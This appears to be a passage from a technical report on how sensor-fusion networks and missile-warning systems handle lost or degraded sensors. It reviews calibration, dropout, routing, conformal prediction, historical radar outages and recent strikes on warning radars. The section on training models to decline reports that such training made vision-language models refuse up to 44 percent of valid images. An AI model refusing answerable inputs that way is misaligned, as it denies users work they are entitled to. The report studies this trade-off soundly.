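### When fused confidence is below that of one sensor

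Confidence can also be compared when no sensor has failed. A network can have one classifier for the combined data and another for each modality, and the fused confidence is sometimes lower than that of a single modality. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this on four sets of video clips of people's actions, combining the video with optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves between frames. They found that it happened more often in misclassified clips than in correctly classified ones, with increases of 32.4 percent on HMDB51, 23.1 percent on EPIC-Kitchens, 52.4 percent on HAC and 22.0 percent on Kinetics-600.

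Liu and colleagues suggest that misclassified clips often contain conflicting signals, which make the combined answer less certain. This is useful because ordinary confidence is a weak filter for errors. In the plain fused networks, a confidence threshold that accepted 95 percent of the right answers also accepted 52 to 77 percent of the wrong ones.

The same sign appears in the worked example, even though its reasoner makes no arithmetic errors. When both sensors report, the fused confidence in "attack" is 91 percent, but either sensor alone would support "no attack" at 99 percent. When only the infrared reports, the fused confidence in "no attack" is 99.9 percent, below the 99.9999 percent that the silent radar alone would support. The sign therefore appears whenever at least one sensor reports, and errors are more common in those periods. The top answer is wrong about 9 times in 100 when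 both sensors report, once in 1,000 when one does, and once in ten million when neither does.

But these periods also include every case where the estimate correctly indicates an attack. An operator who dismissed all estimates with this sign would be ignoring warnings that are right 91 times in 100. The sign is a reason to check the separate reports, as the bomber command officers did in 1980.

Liu and colleagues use the finding in training by adding a penalty whenever the fused confidence is below that of a single modality. A network can avoid the penalty by lowering the single modality's confidence, which they expect to curb overconfidence, or by raising the fused confidence, which would remove the warning sign. Their full method also trains on examples with features swapped between the two inputs. In their tests, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than earlier methods did,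 so the penalty doesn't seem to have done the harm it could have.

These tests had both inputs present, but the sign can fail to appear after a sensor is lost. In the example, the network that treats a lost radar as one that detects nothing is 99.9 percent confident that there is no attack after an infrared alarm, compared with 99.0 percent from infrared alone. The two figures should match when the radar's loss is unrelated to an attack, so developers could run an infrared-only network beside the fused one and flag any gap between their confidence figures.

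### Calibration for each set of sensors

Neither comparison shows whether answers given with 90 percent confidence are right nine times in ten. Checking that requires cases with known answers, separated by which sensors were working. Suppose a network gives 90 percent confidence to 1,000 answers with both sensors working and to another 1,000 with the radar lost. If it is right 950 times with both sensors and 850 times without the radar, it is right 1,800 times in 2,000, or 90 percent. A test on all 2,000 answers together finds no calibration error, although the confidence is too low with both sensors and too high without the radar.

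Averaging separate results hides less, but it can still hide a serious fault. Li and colleagues averaged calibration error over the 15 possible combinations of one or more of four scan types. An average of about 3.5 percent could mean an error of about 3.5 percent for every combination, or 2 percent for fourteen of them and 25 percent for the other.

Azizi (2026), in *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities*, measured each combination of inputs separately. The networks predicted a number and a range around it that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. Azizi set the width of the range using complete data, then replaced an input with zeros without giving the network a mask. The last column of the table shows the alternative of setting a single width from all the incomplete combinations together.

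| Data and missing input | True value in range, width set on complete data | True value in range, one width for all gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss rental listings, no text | 91% | 97% |
| Swiss rental listings, no images | 87% | 95% |
| Swiss rental listings, no text or images | 79% | 92% |
| Face photographs, no text | 95% | 99.8% |
| Face photographs, no images | 76% | 93% |
| Face photographs, no text or images | 76% | 93% |

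On the face data, losing the text did not raise the share of true values that fell outside the predicted range, but losing the images raised it from one in twenty to about one in four. The range was equally wide in every case, so a user would have seen the same stated precision after either loss. It was wider than necessary when the text was missing and too narrow when the images were. Azizi restored coverage to about 95 percent by recalibrating for each set of inputs, a form of conformal prediction, but this made the ranges more than twice as wide when the face images were missing.

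Few studies test whether a model's confidence stays calibrated when an input disappears. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) reviews about a dozen methods for handling missing modalities and reports that none of them measures this. Moayedikia has a reason to stress the gap, because the paper proposes a method to fill it. But the results in earlier sections for driving detectors, pedestrian detectors and image-text models fit the description, since they are all accuracy scores. Mean average precision uses a detector's confidence scores only to rank its detections, so it would not change if every score were halved.

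Some work partly fills this gap. Li and colleagues reported calibration error in 2025, but only as an average, and Azizi reported coverage for each set of inputs. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) measures calibration on clean and corrupted inputs for models that combine text, images and audio, and counts how many wrong answers come with high confidence. It relies on the models' own labels of low, medium or high confidence, and notes that these may be less reliable than probabilities taken from inside the network. Ma and colleagues raised the subject in 2023, but they point out that their measure differs from calibration error because it does not take the right answers into account. Moayedikia mentions inspections that combine ground-penetrating radar with infrared cameras as a case where one input is often unavailable, but the paper's tests use spoken and written digits, sentiment in video clips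 and humour in talks.

Testers of a warning network would have to check the probability of attack itself, separately for each set of working sensors, because the usual calibration error can be small even when that probability is badly wrong. After an infrared alarm, the network that treats a lost radar as one that detected nothing is overconfident by only 0.9 points. Li and colleagues measured 3 to 4 points in their tumour networks, so a tester might well accept the smaller error, even though it means the network understates the probability of attack tenfold. All the attacks in such a test would be simulated, so the result would depend on how common the testers assumed attacks to be.

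The simulation would also have to include realistic causes of sensor loss. Switching off the radar at random in recorded data tests only losses unrelated to an attack. Azizi warns that new calibration data is needed when the cause of the missing data changes.

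## Training for lost sensors and declining to answer

Engineers can include sensor losses in a network's training, or they can leave the network alone and add a check on its inputs or answers. Each of these remedies has worked in published experiments, but they depend to varying degrees on four conditions:

- something detects the loss
- the training data included losses of that kind
- there are enough cases with known answers to set the network's confidence
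- no adversary chose the failure.

A self-driving car usually comes close to meeting all four, but a missile-warning network would have trouble meeting any of them, mainly because no nuclear attack has ever been recorded.

### Removing sensors during training

Modality dropout adds one step to ordinary training. Before the network processes an example, the software sometimes removes a whole modality at random and keeps the right answer the same. A pedestrian detector then has to find the person in the colour image alone, and the usual correction adjusts its weights for that case. If the software removes the infrared data from a share q₁ of the examples and the radar data from a share q₂, training minimises

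(1 − q₁ − q₂) × E(both) + q₁ × E(radar only) + q₂ × E(infrared only)

where E is the network's average error with those inputs. Ordinary training minimises only E(both).

Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026) trained *MambaFusion*, a driving detector that combines cameras and LiDAR, with a dropout rate of 15 percent. Its mean average precision on the nuScenes recordings was 74.9 with both sensors, about 64 without cameras (85 percent of the full score) and about 50 without LiDAR (67 percent). Even without LiDAR, it scored higher than BEVFormer, a camera-only detector that scores about 42.

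Narayanan and colleagues did not report results for the same network trained without dropout. MambaFusion also estimates how reliable each sensor is in each area, which may account for some of its robustness. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives broader evidence for dropout. CMT and MetaBEV, two detectors trained with dropped sensors, scored 38.3 and 39.0 without LiDAR. Six of the seven other earlier fused detectors scored between 0 and 0.2, while the seventh, which was designed for missing sensors, scored 35.0. These detectors differ in other ways too, but the gap is very large.

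Dropout helps less when a sensor fails only in part. MambaFusion scored 46.0 when the LiDAR lost part of its field of view, lower than with no LiDAR at all. It had trained with whole sensors removed, so it had probably not learned to handle a LiDAR that covered only some directions.

If a missing input can look like a real reading, dropout also needs a modality mask. In the worked example, if the software replaced the radar data with "no track" in a third of the training examples and provided no mask, even a perfect learner would output about 0.4 percent after an infrared alarm, whether the radar was missing or silent. The correct output is 1 percent when the radar is missing and 0.1 percent when it is silent.

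With a mask, the network can learn both figures. But the software removes radar data equally often from attacks and from quiet periods, so the network learns the 1 percent for a radar lost by chance, not the 17 percent for a radar that an enemy has probably destroyed.

### A separate decoder for each combination of sensors

In most fused detectors, a single decoder turns the data from all the sensors into boxes around objects. It starts from a fixed number of candidates, each tied to a point near the car, and refines them. MoME, Park and colleagues' detector, has three decoders, one for camera data, one for LiDAR data and one for both.

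The model has a camera decoder, a LiDAR decoder and a combined decoder, which first learn from complete data. The decoders are then frozen while a router is trained. The router is a small network that examines the camera and LiDAR features around each candidate and sends the candidate to one decoder. During this second stage, a third of the examples have no LiDAR data and another third have no camera data. The router learns to choose the camera decoder when LiDAR is missing, the LiDAR decoder when the cameras are missing, and the combined decoder when both are present.

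The table compares MoME with CMT, which has a single decoder and also trains with dropped sensors, and with SparseFusion, the best of the earlier detectors on undamaged data. Scores are mean average precision on nuScenes.

| Fault | SparseFusion | CMT | MoME | MoME's candidates sent to both / LiDAR / camera decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 94% / 0% / 6% |
| No LiDAR | 0 | 38.3 | 42.5 | 8% / 0% / 92% |
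| LiDAR covers only 120° | 24.0 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 38% / 0% / 62% |
| Half the objects return no LiDAR points | 65.2 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 90% / 0% / 10% |
| No camera images | 59.7 | 61.7 | 63.6 | 0% / 100% / 0% |
| Mud on the camera lenses | 67.2 | 65.0 | 65.6 | 81% / 15% / 4% |

The third row shows the benefit of routing each candidate separately. The LiDAR missed two-thirds of the surroundings, and the router sent 62 percent of the candidates to the camera decoder, although it had never trained on a partial loss. Under faults, the model kept an average of 80.5 percent of its fault-free score, compared with 74.1 percent for a version whose router processed the whole scene at once.

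The router did worse when a sensor still returned data, but of poor quality. With mud on the lenses, MoME scored lower than SparseFusion, which had no router. In fog and snow, the router sent 99 and 95 percent of the candidates to the combined decoder, much as it did in clear weather. Park and colleagues leave better training for rare failures to future work.

A simpler design, which ran all three decoders and kept the most confident answer, scored 33.4 with both sensors working, compared with 70.3 for a single decoder. The decoders' confidence scores were not comparable because each decoder had learned separately. The design looked robust on one measure, since its average score under faults was 113 percent of its score without them, but only because its score without faults was so low.

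A missile-warning version would have an infrared decoder, a radar decoder and a combined one. If the radar failed by chance, the router would pick the infrared decoder, which would correctly output 1 percent after an alarm. A working LiDAR nearly always gets echoes from the road and nearby objects, so an empty scan indicates a fault, but a working warning radar usually has no missile tracks to report. If the router received only tracks from the radar, it could mistake a working radar for a failed one, and the model would output 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. The router would need some signal that a working radar produces even when there are no missiles to track, such as receiver noise or echoes from known satellites.

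### Removing a failed sensor before fusion

A failure gate removes bad data before the network combines its inputs, whereas a router chooses which decoder to use. Gao, Ying and colleagues (2026) built such a gate in *M3F-UAV* for a system that locates drones and chooses which narrow radio beam a base station should use to reach them. The system takes colour images, depth maps, LiDAR points and measurements of the radio channel between drone and station.

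Each input has its own encoder, and a small classifier labels the encoder's output as normal or failed. The software discards any input labelled as failed and passes the rest to the fusion network, which was trained with inputs missing at random. The table shows how often the system chose the best beam when one input had failed. With all four inputs working, it chose the best beam 89 percent of the time.

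| Failed input | Failed data left in | Failed data removed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 54% | 82% |
| Depth maps | 52% | 85% |
| LiDAR points | 77% | 86% |
| Radio channel | 40% | 78% |

Corrupted data did more harm than missing data in every row. Noise in the radio channel input halved accuracy, and removing that input restored most of what was lost.

These figures probably show the best that a gate could do. Gao and colleagues don't report how many failures the classifiers missed or how often they rejected good data, but the accuracies with the gate almost exactly match those of versions tuned without the failed input, as they would if the classifiers never made a mistake. The failures were easy to detect, because the software blacked out the images completely or added severe noise to the other data. The classifiers trained on the same kinds of failure, the scenes were simulated, and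 only one input failed at a time.

A stale radar frame would be harder to detect because it is a copy of a real one, so a classifier that examines one frame at a time would not flag it. The software could compare successive frames or check their time stamps, but engineers would have to anticipate that fault.

A gate can also remove good data. If developers trained it mostly on decades of quiet radar recordings, tracks from a large missile attack would look unlike anything it had classified as normal. If the gate discarded them as a fault, the estimate in the worked example would fall from 91 percent to 1 percent.

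### Answers that come as a set

Conformal prediction changes the form of the network's answer without changing the network. The software outputs a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent, instead of one answer with a confidence figure.

Suppose a trained network classifies objects on a road, and its developers have 99 labelled cases that they did not use in training. They score each case as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the right answer, so a high score means the network did badly. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, say 0.8, as a threshold. For a new object, the software outputs every answer whose score is at most 0.8, which means every answer to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.2. If the network gives "pedestrian" 0.70, "cyclist" 0.25 and "car" 0.05, the software outputs "pedestrian" and "cyclist".

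The 90 percent comes from ranking the scores from smallest to largest. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of ranking in the first 90, in which case it is within the threshold and the set contains the right answer. For an error rate α and n calibration cases, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest calibration score, where the brackets mean rounding up.

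Conformal prediction works however bad the network is, because a bad network gets a high threshold and therefore large sets of possible answers. A set that contains every possible answer amounts to abstention. The argument fails if the new case differs systematically from the calibration cases, for example because it lacks a sensor that all of them had.

### A threshold for each combination of sensors

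Moayedikia's method, published in August 2026, sorts the calibration cases by their modality mask and sets a separate threshold for each group. With two modalities there are three groups (both, the first alone, the second alone), and with M modalities there are 2^M − 1. At run time, the software uses the threshold that matches the input's mask.

The method also changes how the network expresses doubt. For each answer, each modality contributes an amount of evidence, e, that is zero or more. With K possible answers, the evidence from two modalities for the same answer combines as

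e = e₁ × e₂ / K + e₁ + e₂

and the probability of an answer is (e + 1) divided by the total of (e + 1) over all the answers. Take two answers, "launch" and "no launch", with infrared evidence of 8 for a launch and 0 against. The probability of a launch is 9/10. A missing radar contributes zero evidence for both answers, so the probability stays at 0.9. A radar that also contributed 8 for a launch would raise it to 49/50, and a silent radar that contributed 8 against would lower it to 0.5. The formula therefore keeps a missing radar distinct from a silent one, as long as the network has learned to treat silence as evidence. Moayedikia's network also combines in some evidence from its fused layers, so the full system is less simple than this.

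The table shows how often the sets contained the right answer when the target was 90 percent.

| Task and number of possible answers | One threshold, all inputs | One threshold, some inputs missing | Threshold per mask, all inputs | Threshold per mask, some inputs missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written and spoken digits (10) | 89% | 67% | 89% | 89% |
| Sentiment in video clips (7) | 88% | 94% | 89% | 90% |
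| Humour in talks (2) | 90% | 95% | 91% | 90% |

When an input was missing, prediction sets built with a single threshold left out the correct digit a third of the time. On the other two tasks, a single threshold was too cautious, so a developer would have had to test each combination to learn the direction of the error.

The comparison may exaggerate the benefit on digits. By the rank argument, a single threshold set on the same mix of complete and incomplete cases as the test would have covered 90 percent overall. The threshold used covered only 74 percent, so the calibration cases evidently had a different mix, perhaps complete inputs only. A fairer baseline would probably have come closer to the target overall while still missing it for some combinations.

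The honest sets were also large, averaging 5.65 of the ten possible answers on digits, compared with 1.79 for the single threshold. Uncertainty is appropriate when a spoken digit can't be made out, but a set containing half the digits is of little use to anyone who has to act on it.

Moayedikia's guarantee has three main requirements. The mask must correctly record which inputs are present, because a stale radar feed marked as present gets the wrong threshold. Each group needs at least 1/α calibration cases, or ten for a 90 percent target, and about 100 for a stable threshold. Within each group, the new cases must also resemble the calibration cases. This last requirement is easy to violate by accident. An early version of Moayedikia's simulated data violated it by using different class centres for the calibration and test cases. In the reported tests, software chose which inputs were missing,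 so the reason an input was missing was unrelated to the correct answer.

If the new cases differ from the calibration data, coverage can fall by as much as the total-variation distance between their distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are. Suppose 1 percent of the infrared alarms in the calibration data with the radar missing were attacks, but in a war the share is 17 percent. The distance is at least 16 points, so a 90 percent guarantee drops to 74 percent or less.

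The guarantee can also hold without being useful. In the worked example, 99 of every 100 infrared alarms with the radar missing are false, so a set containing only "no launch" is right 99 percent of the time. That exceeds a 90 percent target, but the set omits "launch" in every real attack. If the developers raised the target to 99.5 percent, every set after such an alarm would have to contain both answers. To guarantee that the set contains "launch" in 90 percent of attacks, they would need a separate threshold based on calibration cases that were attacks.

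### Training a model to decline

The remaining remedy trains the model to decline when it cannot answer. Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to training data in which every question has a suitable image, so they add unsuitable ones. The model first learns to pick out the proper image for each question from among several wrong ones. Each question then appears four times in training, once each with its proper image, a black image, a different image from the same field and an image from another field. The model should decline to answer in the last three cases.

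Ahmed and colleagues applied this recipe to ten models in 15 training runs, using 3,000 questions for training and another 1,000 for testing. The share of unsuitable images that produced a mirage fell in every run, from 45–88 percent before training to 3–18 percent after. These rates come from an automatic judge and are probably too high. The table shows the average of four runs of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that differed only in their random starting point.

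| Input | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Black image: mirages | 74% | 0.4% |
| Image from another field: mirages | 24% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image from the same field: mirages | 38% | 24% |
| Proper image: model declined anyway | 2.6% | 15% |

Most of the remaining errors came from plausible wrong images, such as another patient's chest X-ray. The model can reject such an X-ray only by checking its details against the question, whereas it can reject a black image without considering the question. The closest equivalent in sensor fusion is a stale frame, which is real data of the right kind, but captured at a different time.

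The drawback is that the model also refused 3.5 to 25 percent of good images across the four runs, and the runs with the fewest mirages refused most. A second model, InternVL3-8B, refused 6 percent of good images after one run and 44 percent after another. In the second run, its accuracy on good images fell from 53 percent before training to 36 percent. Engineers can trade fewer refusals for more mirages after training by lowering the score of the response that declines. In one run, this cut refusals from 29 to 10 percent while mirages rose from about 6 to 10 percent.

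The training examples have to include the kinds of bad input the model will receive. When Ahmed and colleagues added only black images, mirages on black images disappeared, but mirages on wrong images rose to 92 percent. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about proper images left the overall mirage rate at 77 percent. In training, wrong images picked at random worked as well as carefully matched ones.

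The training's effect carried over to new subjects. When the team left one of the ten fields out of training, the mirage rate on that field averaged 9.0 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for a model trained on all ten. On an outside benchmark whose wrong images came from a different procedure, the rate fell from 38 to 5 percent. The trained model's refusals also rose from 22 to 75 percent as the team blurred a correct image. That seems a sensible response to degraded data, although a slightly blurred image may still contain the answer.

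A warning network could be trained to give a third output, "insufficient evidence", when radar data were missing or stale. But this would discard information, because the network would give the same output for an alarm with a 1 percent chance of being an attack as for one with a 17 percent chance. Only infrared data are available early in a long-range attack, so a network that declined whenever it lacked radar would also decline throughout those minutes. If it refused good inputs as often as Qwen2.5-VL-7B did, a network that gave one judgement a day would decline on about 54 days a year with every sensor working. An image model's refusal rate may not carry over to a warning network, but officers would soon learn to ignore a network that declined this often.

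### The four conditions in missile warning

The table sets the five remedies against the four conditions.

| Remedy | What detects the loss | Losses it covers | Labelled cases it needs | A loss chosen by an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modality dropout | A mask, if gaps can look like real readings | Mainly whole sensors | For training | Treated as a chance loss |
| Routing | The router | Whole sensors, and areas with no data | For training | Treated as a chance loss |
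| Failure gate | A classifier for each sensor | Kinds of failure in its training data | For training, with examples of failed data | Missed if false data look normal |
| Threshold per mask | A mask | Combinations with enough cases | About 100 for each mask | The guarantee weakens or fails |
| Training to decline | The model | Kinds of bad input in its training data | For training, but engineers can make the bad inputs | Plausible false data often pass |

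Warning systems come closest to meeting the first condition. Operators already report outages within minutes through a separate channel, and software could turn those reports into a mask. But a two-value mask would not be enough, because it could not mark stale data or show that a radar is working but the missiles are still below its horizon.

The second condition is harder to meet because a war could disable several sensors at once. Developers can delete any combination of sensors from simulated data, so dropout could cover them all. But with twenty sensors, setting a stable threshold for every combination would require over 100 million labelled cases. Moayedikia suggests pooling similar combinations when cases are scarce, which gives a weaker guarantee because it applies to the pool as a whole and not to each combination.

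Recorded cases are even rarer. Satellites and radars have recorded many real launches, including missile tests, so developers know what a single missile looks like. They have no recording of an attack, which would involve many missiles, jamming and destroyed radars. Even false alarms are rare. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences in eighteen months, or about 98 a year. If each counted as one alarm and radar data were missing 1 percent of the time, about one alarm a year would occur without radar data. Collecting the 100 cases needed for a stable threshold would take about a century, and all of them would presumably be false alarms.

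Simulation can make up for the shortage of real attacks. A set that contains "launch" in 99.9 percent of attacks would need at least 1,000 simulated attacks for every mask, which a computer could easily produce. But the guarantee would then apply only to attacks drawn from the simulator. Nobody can measure how much simulated attacks differ from real ones, so nobody can work out how much of the guarantee would hold in a real attack.

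An enemy's choices directly affect the last condition. Developers could allow for this by removing radar data from simulated attacks more often than from quiet periods. If they removed it from 20 percent of attacks and 1 percent of quiet periods, and kept attacks as rare in training as in the worked example, a perfect learner would output the 17 percent. But the 20 percent is a guess, and training would build it into the network's weights, where an officer could not see or change it during a crisis.

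Training a network to decline without radar normally protects its users from false estimates, but it has a further weakness. An enemy who knows about the training can jam or destroy the radar to choose when the network stops giving estimates.

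## How radar and infrared coverage has been lost

Warning coverage has been lost to equipment faults and natural events as well as to enemy jamming and attack. Since 1961, a faulty telephone relay, a solar storm and the slow failure of old satellites have each cut off part of a nuclear power's warning system. In the first two cases, officers who had lost their radar data prepared for an attack that was not coming. More recently, drones have damaged warning radars in Russia and Qatar.

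### A telephone relay and a solar storm

On 24 November 1961, the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, lost contact with NORAD and the missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, at the same time. Officers believed the backup lines ran along separate routes, so a chance failure of every line seemed almost impossible. A Soviet strike on the radar would have explained the silence, and the command ordered bomber crews to start their engines.

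The command kept a bomber circling near Thule to check on the radar, and its crew reported by radio that the base was intact. The radar had worked throughout, but all the lines passed through one relay station in Colorado, where an overheated motor had cut them off.

The officers' inference would have been sound if the lines had been separate. If each of three lines is dead for one minute in every 1,000 and the faults are unrelated, all three are dead together for about one minute in 1,900 years, so an attack is a good explanation even if attacks are very unlikely. But if all three lines pass through one relay that is dead for one minute in 100,000, they all go dead together about every ten weeks. A fusion network that learned from a diagram showing separate lines would make the same mistake as the officers.

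In the next loss, on 23 May 1967, heavy interference swamped the three radars in Alaska, Greenland and England that watched for missiles coming over the Arctic. Egypt had just announced that it was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and the Six-Day War began two weeks later. American commanders regarded jamming of these radars as a possible act of war, and the Air Force readied more aircraft.

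The interference came from a large solar flare, which produced a burst of radio noise at the radars' frequencies while the Sun was in their field of view. Radars detect very faint echoes, so strong noise at the same frequency hides them, whether it comes from a jammer or the Sun. Delores Knipp and colleagues, who reconstructed the episode in 2016, found that military solar forecasters explained the interference in time to prevent a more serious response.

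The United States had no infrared warning satellites in regular service in 1967, so there was no second type of sensor to check. Observations of the Sun, which were not part of the missile-warning data, explained the interference. A fusion network that received solar observations as an input could learn to discount this kind of interference. Without them, a solar storm and a jammer would produce much the same input.

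### Russian satellites and radars

Russia lost its infrared coverage gradually. Its missile-warning satellites belonged to the Soviet-designed Oko system, and their replacements were years late. The last one in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the ground, failed in 2014. Two others, in elongated orbits, could watch the American missile fields for only part of each day, and they had also stopped working by early 2015. The first satellite of the new system, Tundra, reached orbit in November 2015.

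For most of 2015, Russia seems to have had no working infrared warning satellite. Its ground radars still covered the main approaches, and analysts who followed the system generally did not treat the gap as an emergency. But Russia lost the warning that satellites give before a missile rises above the radars' horizon, and it could no longer confirm a radar track with another type of sensor.

A gap this long is a severe case of the shift that Zhou and colleagues studied, in which the rate of missing data changes after training. A satellite feed might ordinarily fail for minutes, but in 2015 it was absent for months. A network whose training data rarely included such gaps would have had to work without infrared data every day.

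Warning radars have themselves been attacked in the war in Ukraine. On 23 May 2024, drones struck the warning radar station at Armavir in southern Russia. A satellite image taken that day shows significant damage to the south-west-facing radar, according to TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*. Three days later, another drone attack targeted a warning radar near Orsk, roughly 1,500 km from the front line, but the extent of any damage there remained unclear. Sources in Ukrainian intelligence told reporters that Ukraine was responsible for both attacks.

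The cause was clear within days, but officials disagreed about its significance. Ukrainian officials said Russia used the radars to track Ukrainian military activity. American officials doubted that the radars played much part in the war and told Kyiv they were worried because the stations help Russia detect a nuclear attack. Russia's published nuclear policy already listed attacks on sites essential to its nuclear response as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons.

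TWZ points out that a country with fewer radars has fewer ways to check whether a track is false. The attacks also weaken the assumption that only a country planning a nuclear strike would have reason to destroy such a radar. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the attack on Armavir could not have been preparation for a Ukrainian nuclear strike.

### The radar in Qatar

The United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at bases across the region. One target was the AN/FPS-132, a very large warning radar in Qatar. It has three fixed faces, each covering 120 degrees, and can detect ballistic missiles up to about 5,000 km away.

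Qatar owns the radar, although American personnel probably help to run it (The Aviationist, 2026). Many reports call it American, but Newell's *Hanscom awards $1 billion for Qatar's new radar*, a US Air Force announcement, presents it as part of Qatar's own missile defences, to be built by an American contractor. Hayes lists six ground radars that were tasked under the 2011 instruction with warning of attack on North America, none of them in the Gulf. Losing the Qatari radar therefore mainly affected warning of missiles fired within the region, although the radar also shared data with the wider American network.

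The strike took place on 28 February, though it is sometimes dated to March, probably because the first clear satellite images came out on 3 March. Qatari officials described it at a press conference that day, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs statement *Armed Forces Interrupted Waves of Iranian Missiles, No Casualties* (2026). They counted 65 ballistic missiles and 12 drones and said their forces had intercepted all but three. Two missiles reached Al Udeid, the main American air base in the country, and one drone "targeted an early warning radar". The statement did not mention damage to the radar.

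Iran claimed far more. Its Revolutionary Guards announced the same afternoon that a missile had struck the radar, and The Express Tribune's *Iran claims it destroyed US missile tracking radar in Qatar* (2026) shows how reports that the radar was "completely destroyed" spread within hours. The evidence since then supports a narrower account:

| Question | Iran's account | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
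| Did Iran hit the radar? | Yes | Yes, according to satellite images and an American official |
| With what weapon? | A missile | Probably a drone |
| How badly? | Destroyed | At least one of the three faces damaged |
| Does it still work? | No | Impaired in early March, with no public confirmation of its state since |

Planet Labs images analysed by researchers at the Middlebury Institute show debris from one of the radar's three faces on the roof of the main building, along with water from firefighting. The damaged face looks north, towards Iran, according to Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Blinding US Eyes in the Middle East*. UNITED24 Media reported that the other two faces might still work if the strike had spared the equipment inside. An American official confirmed damage that impaired the radar's operation, according to The Yeshiva World's *Iran Has Hit Several Radars That Underpin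 U.S. Missile Defenses*.

In early March, Ynetnews quoted the military analyst Ron Ben-Yishai as saying that the strike had not completely disabled the radar and that crews were repairing it with American parts. He said the damage had shortened the warning time for missiles fired at Israel and Jordan, and that radars on American destroyers in the Gulf were filling the gap. Photographs from the site that Al Jazeera published in April show burnt components and wiring, but The Aviationist concluded that nobody could tell from them whether the radar still partly worked.

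No official has since said publicly whether it does. *Iran strikes on US Mideast bases first took out early-warning systems*, an Associated Press story carried by The Times of Israel at the end of October, reported that the US military's Central Command has refused to specify damage to its bases. Outside checks became harder soon after the strike. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Planet Labs began holding back new images of the region on 6 March, at first for four days and then for fourteen.

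A radar with two of its three faces working would be degraded, and a mask with a single entry for "radar" could not describe that partial loss. The two faces would cover 67 percent of the horizon, which would rate yellow on the American coverage scale. The same damage could rate red if the area of interest were Iran alone.

The attack was part of a wider campaign. At a base in Jordan, Iran destroyed or badly damaged an AN/TPY-2, the radar that guides the American THAAD missile-defence system. It also attacked AN/TPY-2s in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Manufacturers had built only 16 of these radars for all customers, according to TWZ, so replacing one could take years.

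Scanlon (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* that Iran's launches had fallen by more than 90 percent by late March, but that the remaining attacks concentrated on radars, communications terminals, refuelling aircraft and an airborne radar plane. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Scanlon that the choice of targets looked deliberate. The Associated Press analysis found Iran had first aimed at warning systems and aircraft hangars, which cleared the way for later strikes on other buildings. Data from these radars were therefore missing not at random.

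People also misjudged which equipment Iran had hit. A video from 28 February shows a drone flying into a large white dome at the American naval base in Bahrain, and many viewers took the dome for a missile-defence radar. Later satellite images indicated that the drone had damaged satellite communications terminals, which stand under similar domes, so the base appears to have lost a data link rather than a sensor. Attacks on radars continued into the autumn, and in November Gulf Times' *Iran targets US radar system in Bahrain* (2026) reported another.

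### Sensors that degrade without disappearing

A sensor can also lose much of its ability while it still sends data. The most serious example for radar is blackout. A nuclear explosion high above the ground knocks electrons loose from the thin air, and these absorb radio waves that pass through them. The loss in decibels, a scale on which every 10 decibels cut the signal's power tenfold, falls roughly with the square of the radar's frequency:

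loss ∝ 1 / f²

Large warning radars like the one in Qatar work at about 440 megahertz, while an AN/TPY-2 works at about 10,000. That is about 23 times higher, so the low-frequency radar loses about 500 times (23 squared) as many decibels. A cloud that weakened the low-frequency radar's echo by 50 decibels, to a hundred-thousandth of its power, would weaken the AN/TPY-2's by only 0.1 decibels, or about 2 percent.

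Blackout affects only the part of the sky behind the cloud. The radar keeps tracking satellites elsewhere and passes its own equipment checks, but detects nothing in the blacked-out region. A fusion network could interpret the lack of detections as a working radar finding no missiles, unless its software had the explosion's location. The same explosion can also produce infrared glare and damage satellites, so one weapon can degrade both types of sensor that dual phenomenology relies on.

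Infrared satellites are also vulnerable to dazzling, in which a bright source overloads the detectors. The detectors then produce very strong signals instead of none, and the glare may hide a real plume nearby. A powerful enough laser can damage the detectors permanently. In the autumn of 1975, intense infrared light over the Soviet Union repeatedly dazzled American satellites, and press reports suggested that the Soviet Union was testing a laser. In December, the Pentagon concluded that the light came from fires on gas pipelines. Glare can also cause false launch detections, as in the Soviet alarm of 1983.

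A cyberattack can block, alter or delay data from a working sensor. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, attackers disabled thousands of modems on a commercial satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used. The United States and the European Union publicly blamed Russia in May. Altered data may be harder to notice than dead modems because it may give no sign of a fault. Hayes notes that the same American satellites and ground stations serve both strategic warning and warning of shorter-range missiles, so a fault in them could affect both.

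Old data can cause errors even when every part of the system works as designed. Under SI 534-16, the 2011 instruction on missile warning, warning messages travel over both a fast line that may not survive an attack and a slower one that is more likely to. The receiving software has to delete the late copy and track each message's age. A network that counted the late copy as a second detection would count a single plume twice, the same error made by a network that relies on a generated radar track.

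### How operators report a loss

SI 534-16 sets out how crews report outages, in most detail for the Theater Event System, the network that warns troops of short-range missiles. Each part of that network has separate ratings for its sensor, data processor and communications, and the worst of the three becomes its overall status. A working sensor whose communications line is down therefore counts as unavailable, as the Thule radar was in 1961.

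When a crew reports an outage under the two-minute rule, the Missile Warning Center tells the commanders in the affected region how much of the whole network still works. The crew reports again when the outage ends. A region's satellite coverage rates green only if two satellites can observe all of it from different angles. Losing one satellite can therefore lower the rating even though the other would still detect a launch.

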